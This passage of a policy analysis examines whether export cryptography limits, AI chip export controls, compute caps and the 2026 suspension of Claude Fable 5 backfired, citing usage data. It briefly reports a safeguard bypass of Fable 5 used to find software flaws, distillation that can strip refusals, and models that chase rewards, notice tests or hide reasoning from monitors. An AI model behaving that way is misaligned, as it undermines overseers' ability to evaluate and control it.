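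The attack was practical because 92% of the vulnerable popular sites used one of two 512-bit primes. The team spent a week on preparatory calculations for each prime and could then break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

Repairs to servers were quick at first. The share of servers that accepted RSA export keys fell from 36.7% to 6.5% within a week and to 1.8% a year later. Most of the affected sites appeared to belong to content delivery networks such as Akamai, which host copies of other organisations' websites, so a few companies could fix most of the problem. Software makers also corrected the FREAK bug, and the main browsers began to reject 512-bit Diffie-Hellman numbers. InfoconDB's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, a summary of Adrian's talk, reports that 1% of trusted servers were still open to Logjam in 2016.

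A third flaw, DROWN, became public in March 2016 and involved weak keys in a 1995 version of SSL. About 10% of trusted web servers still supported that version, but 22% were vulnerable because many others shared a key with a server that did. More than three weeks later, 16% were still vulnerable.

### How much harm the weak mode did

None of these studies reports a real victim. The researchers demonstrated FREAK by altering how the NSA's website appeared in a browser they controlled. The lack of reported victims is only weak evidence that nobody was harmed, since a victim would have seen a normal page and an intelligence agency would not have announced its success. But an attacker needed a place on the network, a server that accepted the weak mode and, for FREAK, a browser with the bug, and ordinary criminals had easier ways to steal passwords.

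Software might also have kept some weak keys without any export rule. Adrian and colleagues found the same heavy reuse of 1,024-bit Diffie-Hellman primes, which no export rule had required. They estimated that a government had the resources to do the calculations for one such prime and could then listen in on 18% of popular encrypted sites. Leaked NSA documents were consistent with the agency already attacking virtual private networks in a similar way. But export keys were far easier to break, and an academic team could do it in a week. Without the export rules, there would also have been no separate weak mode to push people into.

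The harm in the 1990s was probably greater, because weak encryption was the default for many people, but it is also poorly documented. The National Research Council describes a break-in at a multinational company's office in China, in which the intruders apparently copied papers and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made that difficult because a Chinese company owned the site.

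The weak export mode became more dangerous as computing became cheaper. Slowing down a chip for export doesn't affect the chips sold at home, but the export mode also put software with strong encryption at risk. The FREAK and Logjam attacks could force an American browser and an American server to use it, even though both supported strong encryption and the rule had ended 15 years earlier.

### What intelligence agencies gained

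The limits did slow the spread of strong encryption. The National Research Council concluded that they had a "nontrivial impact", mainly because American companies dominated the market. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and a government study in January 1996 found no general-purpose foreign software with built-in encryption. Netcraft's figure for January 2000 suggests that the limits still affected many foreign sites then.

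Part of this delay had other causes. Few people used encryption even in the United States, where it was legal at any strength, so foreigners might not have used much even without the limits. Major powers made their own encryption, which export rules could not affect. What the agencies learned from the messages they could read is secret.

The export limits may have helped the agencies most by leaving messages unencrypted, rather than by weakening keys. Diffie and Landau point out that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. If even a few per cent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit encryption, sorting it would have become much harder, even though the agencies could have broken any one message. Sending messages unencrypted was the older substitute here, and it exposed people to every eavesdropper, not just those who could break a 40-bit key.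 Nobody has estimated how many people the limits left without encryption.

Critics said that foreigners would buy strong encryption elsewhere. By March 1996 one company had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, many of them foreign. Most were separate security programs, which are less convenient than encryption built into a browser or an operating system. The Council found basic mistakes when it read the documentation for some of the foreign products, although it did not think American security programs were better on average. One British product accepted a one-character key. Foreign suppliers therefore replaced few of the restricted products in the mid-1990s.

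Foreign users could easily evade the limits by getting past the simple address checks on Netscape's strong-encryption version or by using pirated American software, which cost almost nothing to copy. Production also began to move abroad. RSA Security, an American encryption company, hired foreign developers because importing strong encryption was easier than exporting it.

Lost intelligence and exposed users can't be measured in the same unit, so the backfire condition can't show whether the limits did more harm than good. The best available judgment comes from the Council's 16 experts, 13 of whom had security clearances. They concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and they recommended loosening the export rules.

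The government took about two years to relax the rules for 56-bit products, and another year to drop limits on key length. By then online shopping had created a demand for strong encryption, programmers around the world were sharing it as open-source code, and a bill to relax the controls was heading for a vote in the House of Representatives. According to Diffie and Landau, the US military also wanted looser controls, because it hoped to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and manufacturers would not build strong enough encryption into their domestic products until they could export it.

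## AI chip export controls and limits on training compute

Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best chips, and since October 2022 the US government has used that position to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can get. Some researchers want governments to limit training compute directly, by licensing large training runs or banning those above a set size. There are four years of evidence on the effects of chip controls, but no government has yet capped training compute.

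### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the first limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). These limits stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes. BIS has changed the rules repeatedly since.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
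| October 2022 | China needs a licence for chips above limits on both processing speed and connection speed |
| October 2023 | Connection speed no longer counts, and many weaker chips need a licence too |
| December 2024 | Limits on fast memory chips, and 140 more organisations on a trade blacklist |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the next administration chose not to enforce |
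| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, in place of a presumption of refusal |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale, and for sales to five more countries |

The government justifies the controls on national security grounds. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, described the aim as slowing China's growth in chips, supercomputing and AI and keeping "as large a lead as possible". The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says the rules are meant to limit the computing power Chinese companies can get for military and civilian frontier models.

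The government therefore wants China to settle for a less capable substitute, just as a ban on electronic lock-openers works if it leaves burglars with crowbars. The controls would backfire if they eventually left China more capable than open trade would have, or if they created another danger, such as large amounts of computing that nobody outside China can monitor.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) still governs sales of the H200, which is at least a generation behind Nvidia's newest chips. Under its conditions in the Federal Register, a seller can ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to American users, and the buyer must stop banned organisations from using the chips remotely.

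The November 2026 rule covers companies that rent chips instead of buying them. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop them avoiding the limits through data centres in third countries. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs licensed chips if it gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, these would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold several American laws use to define a frontier model. The five added countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though companies with American headquarters can still buy chips there without a licence.

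### Chips redesigned to fit the rule

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing speed and connection speed, so Nvidia made a chip with a slower connection. Its H800 processed data as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips less than half as fast. BIS later said such chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS had overrated connection speed as an obstacle, since manufacturers could understate it or sell chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which came close to the leading American models of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

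BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap after a year. Nvidia's next export chip, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's processing speed but faster memory. It was poor for training but still good for serving customers, because how fast a finished model produces text depends heavily on memory speed.

Nvidia's H800 and H20 chips were new substitutes, like a drug that a laboratory alters to fall outside a ban, but without the extra danger. Nvidia knew who bought them, and the government could restrict them later. The H800 undid most of the rule's intended effect on training for a year, while the H20 undid much less of it.

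### Older and domestic chips

A company that can't buy the best chip can connect many weaker ones. CSIS calls this "radically inefficient, perhaps, but an effective workaround". In 2025, Huawei introduced a system of 384 Chinese-designed chips that computes about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's 72-chip system of the time and uses about four times as much electricity. The extra electricity is expensive, but a country that builds power stations quickly can supply it.

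China also makes better chips than the controls were designed to allow. The 2022 rule was meant to keep Chinese factories from making processors more advanced than 14 or 16 nanometres (a smaller number usually means a faster and more efficient chip). In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer.

Recent attempts to resume American chip sales to China show how far this substitution has gone. BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records listed them as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Deliveries were still negligible in July, amid scrutiny from both Beijing and Washington (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). China let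 ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s in August. By then, Chinese chips had taken over the market, according to James (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 H200s but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them, as Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports. If a chip cost $25,000, those sales came to about 96,000 chips, or 11% of the number approved. Nvidia didn't explain why it stopped.

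Huawei's chips are less capable than Nvidia's and harder for Washington to track, because BIS can count Nvidia's sales but not Huawei's. They are not more dangerous in themselves, since a model behaves the same way on either company's chips and its safety depends on its developer. It is unclear how much of the switch to Huawei the controls caused, because China's government had been funding a domestic chip industry long before 2022.

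### Smuggled and rented chips

Many Chinese companies have kept using the restricted chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server, that is roughly a million H100-generation chips, or about ten times Nvidia's licensed sales in the autumn quarter. The firm hasn't shown how it made its estimate, and smuggling is hard to measure, but even a tenth of that many chips would be enough to train a large model.

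Renting chips was easier because it required no smuggling. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a blacklisted Chinese company, rented Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. CNAS noted in 2023 that the rules had left cloud computing unresolved. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* later called remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would give BIS power over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The November rule instead controls what chip owners may use their chips for.

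Smuggled and rented chips are equally capable, but rented chips are much easier to monitor. A cloud company knows who its customer is and how many chips the customer uses, and it can cut off access in minutes. Nobody can do that with a smuggled chip in a Chinese warehouse. The new rule could therefore move Chinese companies from renting chips to smuggling them, a substitute that outsiders can't supervise.

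It is too early to know whether that will happen. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, and thinks Chinese companies may train their models at home and run them abroad. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get a licence. Enforcement may also be weak. Members of Congress are looking into whether officials mishandled an investigation of chips diverted through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

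### More efficient training and copying

A developer with fewer chips can also try to get more out of each one. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as using better algorithms or data to reach the same capability with less training compute. DeepSeek's engineers wrote special code to work around the H800's slow connections and used only the relevant parts of the model for each word. The final training run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

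Developers everywhere were cutting compute needs several-fold a year, including American ones with plenty of chips. DeepSeek, which people often cite as proof that the controls made Chinese companies more inventive, might therefore have made similar gains without them. It also published its methods, which American companies could then use on better hardware.

Scarce chips may even slow progress in algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that some improvements take huge numbers of operations to develop, because researchers have to train large models to test them. Others, such as better ways of splitting work between chips, need few operations but many chips at once. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that chip controls could slow AI development a good deal if new methods need ever more computing, but will be much less effective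 if they don't.

Another response is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much their models gained from this.

Efficient training is harder to detect than ordinary training because it uses fewer chips. Distillation shows up in the stronger model's usage records, so the American companies have a chance to block it. Distillation is also the only one of these responses that has an obvious way to make the resulting model less safe, because a developer can collect the stronger model's answers on how to do difficult tasks and leave out its refusals to do dangerous ones.

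### Whether the controls have worked

Supporters of the controls can accept nearly all of this evidence. The controls were supposed to slow China down, and every response to them takes money, electricity or time, or carries legal risk. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that selling China the H200 helps it build better frontier models by giving it high-end chips it wouldn't otherwise have.

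The delay is hard to measure. China's best models trail the American ones by months rather than years, but nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls. The controls apply to all of China, so researchers have no unaffected group of Chinese companies for comparison, and American companies differ from Chinese ones in many other ways.

Critics worry more about the long run. When Chinese companies bought from Nvidia, the United States could count the chips, attach conditions and threaten to stop the supply. Each company that moves to Huawei weakens that influence and helps pay for Huawei's next chip. Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the 2023 rules, called them "a big bet" that time and innovation would favour the United States while China tried to replace American technology faster. The slow return of licensed chips, Beijing's willingness to hold back imports that its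 own companies wanted, and the earlier case of Turkey's armed drones all support the critics.

Both sides could be right about different periods. So far the controls seem to have leaked heavily without backfiring, because Chinese companies have probably had less computing than they would have under open trade. The loss of influence is real, but it would matter most in situations that may never arise, such as the two governments wanting to limit AI together and needing to know where the chips were. More open trade might not have kept that influence, given how much China wanted its own industry.

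### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a training run falls under a rule. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ and require safety measures from developers who cross it. A licensing system would require permission before such a run, while a cap would forbid it. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an international cap at 10²⁴.

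The trouble is that the threshold stays fixed while the compute needed for a given capability falls. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to give every model a single capability score *C*, and related it to the number of training operations *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with more compute, and *b* is how good the methods are. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in each family use the same methods at different sizes. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

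*e*^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, it drops to a tenth in ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months. A model that needs 10²⁷ operations today, ten times the American threshold, would by then fall below the threshold with no loss of capability.

The factor of six is very uncertain. Estimates for individual LLaMA families ranged from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mostly because *k* is hard to estimate. The method also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large models. An earlier study found about threefold a year for 2012–2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute in 2023–2025 and found 16-fold to 60-fold a year. That measure may suit a cap better, because regulators must also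 consider developers who reproduce capabilities that others have already reached.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after one year for a model that takes 10²⁶ now | Time until it takes 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 7 months |

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures suggesting that the 10²⁶ threshold is already out of date. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations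 in one run, even if it did nothing to slow its research.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more compute. The statement also doesn't show that Anthropic trained smaller models to avoid the law, since cheaper training saves money with or without a threshold. Anthropic has in fact been asking since June to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, which at sixfold a year would offset about 15 months of progress.

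A regulator could lower the threshold by a factor of six every year, but it would have to watch smaller and smaller projects. Performing 10²⁶ operations in three months takes about 32,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed, and few organisations have that many. After three years of cuts, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10²³ operations, which would take only about 150 H100s, a number that a great many organisations have. The backslashN post raises this problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres, because a project outside those centres could become dangerous sooner than the agreements' designers expected.

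The same arithmetic helps explain why chip controls have not produced a larger gap. A Chinese developer with a tenth of an American rival's training compute and the same methods would reach a given capability about 15 months later. A six-month gap corresponds to only 2.4 times less compute. If frontier models need 10²⁶ operations or fewer, a modest number of smuggled chips is enough for one training run. The controls may do more to limit how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many customers they can serve.

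### What developers would do under a cap

Developers would probably respond to a cap on training compute by training just below it, as Nvidia designed chips just below the export limit. They could also split one large run into several smaller ones, or keep training an old model and count only the new operations. A rule could prevent this by counting all the compute that went into a model, including its earlier versions.

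Developers would also put more effort into efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier models gain 0.55 points of capability a year, of which about 0.3 would continue with training compute held fixed. So a cap would slow progress by a little under half, though given the uncertainty in their estimate, the reduction could be anywhere from a tenth to four fifths. If a cap applied only to single runs, developers could use the spare chips for experiments and find better methods faster. A limit on all computing would be more likely to slow that research too.

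Developers can also spend more computing after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They can use it for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and for letting the finished model work through a problem at length before answering. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan replied that such limits can block a less capable model while allowing a more capable one. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3. A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 but not o3.

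A limit on total training operations would count reinforcement learning, as the 10²⁶ figure for Claude does, according to the backslashN post. Neither kind of limit covers the computing that a finished model uses to answer questions. A developer under a limit could therefore sell a smaller model that uses more computing per answer, and a customer with enough chips could get better answers from it than its training compute suggests.

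Kaplan also argues that this substitution could make models less safe. Developers would train small models heavily with reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores in ways nobody wanted. As evidence, he cites automated tests for misaligned behaviour on four Claude models that went through this later training together. The scores improved steadily with model size, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better).

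The evidence is thin, as Kaplan partly concedes. The largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which could have improved its score. The comparison also varies model size, whereas the argument is about heavier reinforcement learning on a small model. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. The claim that a pretraining cap would lead to less safe models is plausible but untested.

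### Unused hardware after a pause

A pause in large training runs would not necessarily stop chip factories or research. Opponents of a pause argue that unused computing power would pile up, and that developers would use it all at once when the pause ended. Capability would then jump suddenly instead of rising in smaller steps, leaving less time to discover the problems of each new model.

Suppose a pause lasts two years, the computing available for a training run triples each year, and efficiency improves sixfold each year. If developers train nothing during the pause, the first run afterwards can use 9 times as much computing with methods 36 times as efficient, equivalent to 324 times as much training compute. In the formula from Ho and colleagues, that raises capability by 0.168 × ln 324 ≈ 0.97 points, or about 21 months of normal frontier progress. If a cap instead allows runs of the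 old size, developers adopt better methods during the two years, and the first run afterwards gains only from the ninefold growth in hardware. That raises capability by 0.37 points, or about eight months of progress.

On these assumptions, the jump takes developers roughly to where they would have been without the pause. The pause would then have made things worse only if the experience developers would have gained from the models in between is worth more than two years of extra safety research.

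The calculation probably overstates the jump, because companies that can't train larger models have less reason to buy chips and can't test some new methods without large runs. A government could also make the jump smaller by raising the cap gradually. Companies would still buy chips to serve customers, though, and could switch them to training later. The voluntary delays so far have been too short to test this. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. At the sixfold rate, efficiency would improve by about 23% in six weeks.

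*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing that goes to improving its models. Because the limit covers all such work, it removes the incentive to split up training runs or to shift computing from pretraining to reinforcement learning. In the paper's example, the share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. The chips would stay in use, but the company could more than triple the computing it uses to improve its models as soon as the limit ended.

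A company would also have a reason to relabel research as something else. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method of checking company records would not withstand determined cheating, though they think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) suggests counting doubtful cases as research, because wrongly restricting some harmless work does less damage to the limit than missing work that speeds up AI.

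## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market for 19 days, after only three days on sale. Unlike a cap on training compute, which would affect models that don't exist yet, the suspension removed a finished model. It is the closest thing so far to a test of what people do when a government takes away one of the best AI models.

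### From release to reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, especially for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that wanted to find and fix software weaknesses.

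On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, and it made no exception for Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its older models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which was two weeks old.

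On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept Fable 5 barred (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

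The model came back with restrictions. A new filter blocked more harmless coding requests than before and passed them to Opus 4.8. Subscribers could spend at most half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and after that they had to buy credits to use it. Commerce also kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

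Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The immediate cause of the suspension was a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the government first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control agency, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own risk evaluation. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026).

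Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the bypass was narrow and had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The company argued that withdrawing a product for that reason would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every developer the same way. Anthropic later reported that, in its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the controls.

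*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the suspension as the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model. The government had used similar letters to stop chip sales to China. It is unclear whether the law covers a foreigner who uses a model running on an American server.

If Anthropic is right, someone who moved to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws about as easily as before, so the order did nothing about that danger, but switching added no harm. If the government is right that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous, the order reduced the danger even if every user switched to something else. In both cases, the order could backfire only if enough people moved to a model that was easier to misuse than Fable 5, such as one with weaker safeguards or one that nobody could monitor.

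### What Fable 5's users did instead

The best data on switching come from Hua (2026), *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. The paper treats the shutdown as a natural experiment, an event outside people's control that changes conditions for some of them, which lets researchers measure its effect. It studies developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A developer there proposes a change to a project, and somebody merges it in if they accept it. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can add a label naming the model it used.

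Hua found 297 developers who had proposed at least one change naming Fable 5 in the three days before the shutdown. She compared them with 8,908 developers who worked with Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. The table tracks the 297 developers who had named Fable 5.

| Period in 2026 | Changes naming Fable 5, as a share of those with a Claude label | Changes with a Claude label, as a share of all changes | Share of all changes merged within a week |
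|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 9 June, before release | – | 6.7% | 92.7% |
| 9 to 12 June, available | 82.3% | 16.5% | 94.6% |
| 15 to 30 June, suspended | 0.9% | 6.7% | 91.8% |
| 2 to 15 July, restored | 26.9% | 8.1% | 90.5% |

During the suspension, 74.6% of the labelled changes named Opus 4.8. In this report's terms, Opus 4.8 was a legacy substitute, although it was only a few weeks old. It was also weaker than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming test, solving 69.2% of the tasks compared with 80.0%.

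That gap hardly showed in the developers' work. Hua used difference-in-differences to compare the 297 with the control group, and estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of changes merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could be a small loss or a modest gain. Developers with access did not use Fable 5 for every change. Adjusting for that gives an estimated gain of 2.7 points for the changes that did use it, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

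Hua ran 18 versions of the calculation for the suspension, and only one gave a statistically significant gain, which is about what chance would produce. She also studied five other occasions in 2026 when developers moved to a newer Claude model, covering 1,208 developers and 15,442 changes. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). This estimate is more precise because the sample is larger, but it is weaker evidence about cause because those developers chose when to switch.

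Only 26.9% of the labelled changes named Fable 5 after it came back. Some people had probably found they could do without it, but the comparison with 82.3% exaggerates the drop, because Hua selected the group for having used Fable 5 in those first three days, when it was new and many people were trying it out. After the suspension, users also faced the stricter filter and the cap on usage, and Anthropic had just released another new model, Sonnet 5. About a third of the labelled changes in July did not name any model, and most of those came from one developer with a custom label. If the changes that named no model are excluded, Fable 5's share is about 41%.

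### Why the merge rate may miss real differences

Hua checked who had accepted a sample of 2,019 changes. The change's own author had merged it in 95% of cases, and in 90% no other account had approved it. A merge is therefore evidence that the developer thought the work was finished, but not that anyone else found it good.

Suppose a developer wants a new login page. Fable 5 gets it right on the first attempt, while Opus 4.8 needs three rounds of corrections and the developer fixes the last bug by hand. She merges the page the same day either way, so the two models score the same, even though the work with Opus 4.8 takes her an afternoon. Hua also measured the time from proposing a change to merging it, but that would miss most of the extra work, which would come before the developer proposes the change.

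Developers merged 91.8% of all their changes within a week during the suspension, so even a perfect model could have raised that rate by only about eight percentage points. The upper end of Hua's confidence interval is more than half of that.

People averaged 4.8 proposed changes a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, which suggests that the older model did not slow them down a great deal. Hua could not compare this properly with the control group, whose numbers fell throughout the period because of how she had sampled it. The share of changes that developers later reversed was the same for both models (0.30%), but reversals were so rare that this is weak evidence.

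Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give AI models tasks that the older model can already do. That seems plausible. If the next-best model from the same company is good enough for ordinary work, most users have little reason to look for a riskier one, so a restriction is less likely to backfire. The explanation does not cover what happened to the few who wanted Fable 5 for something Opus 4.8 could not do.

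### Whether users left Anthropic

Hua's sample cannot show how many people moved to another company's model. Claude Code adds the label, so work done with a rival's tool is unlabeled and isn't counted. The 74.6% is a share only of work still done with Claude. Of the 253 developers who proposed changes during the suspension, only 84 proposed any with a Claude label. The claim in the study's summary that most former Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8 is known to hold only for this minority.

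The share of changes with a Claude label rose from 6.7% to 16.5% when Fable 5 came out and returned to 6.7% when it was suspended. A large move away from Anthropic should have pushed the share below its earlier level, so the return to 6.7% suggests there wasn't one. This evidence is limited because nobody can tell which tools developers used for the other 93% of changes, or whether they used AI at all.

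The figures people cite as evidence of a move to Chinese models come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models from different companies. *Quantitative Analysis*, a post on a personal website, added up OpenRouter's traffic by company.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
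| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

The post concludes that GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of what Anthropic lost. GLM-5.2, the newest, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, and Z.ai cannot withdraw it or monitor its use. If the post is right, the order pushed some users from a closely monitored American model to one that its maker cannot monitor.

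The numbers do not support that conclusion very well. Anthropic's traffic fell by only 5%, from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion tokens a week (a token is a short piece of text), and was still over a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out. About two thirds of Anthropic's lost share came from growth in the rest of the market. GLM was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the total, according to the post's own daily figures. MiniMax, another Chinese company with cheap models, lost 4.3 points of market share over the same two weeks, more than Anthropic did, so some of GLM's new users may have come from there.

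The larger problem is that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order. New models usually attract a rush of users. *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reports that GLM-5.2 ranked second only to Opus 4.8 on three tests of long programming tasks. It also cost about a fifth as much. Use of GLM would have grown in late June even if Fable 5 had stayed on sale, and no one has data on a similar market where GLM-5.2 was new and Fable 5 was still available.

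The four-day gap allows a rough check. From 13 to 15 June, Fable 5 was gone and GLM-5.2 was not yet out. If users had been looking for a Chinese replacement, traffic to the existing GLM-5.1 should have risen. Instead, it fell to between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day. Two of those days were a weekend, and people may not have wanted the older model. Still, GLM's traffic started growing when GLM-5.2 was released, not when the order was issued.

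Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) is a better source, because Vercel runs a similar service and publishes its own records. GLM-5.2's daily traffic there grew about 50-fold between 16 June and the end of the month, and it ranked 11th among all models in the last week. So its rise was real and not limited to OpenRouter. But open-weight models from four Chinese companies had already been gaining share, from 11% of Vercel's traffic in April to 29% in June, mostly because of DeepSeek. Anthropic received 61% of customers' spending in June, down from 65% in May but about the same as in April. These shares are monthly, so the June figures combine the days before and after the order.

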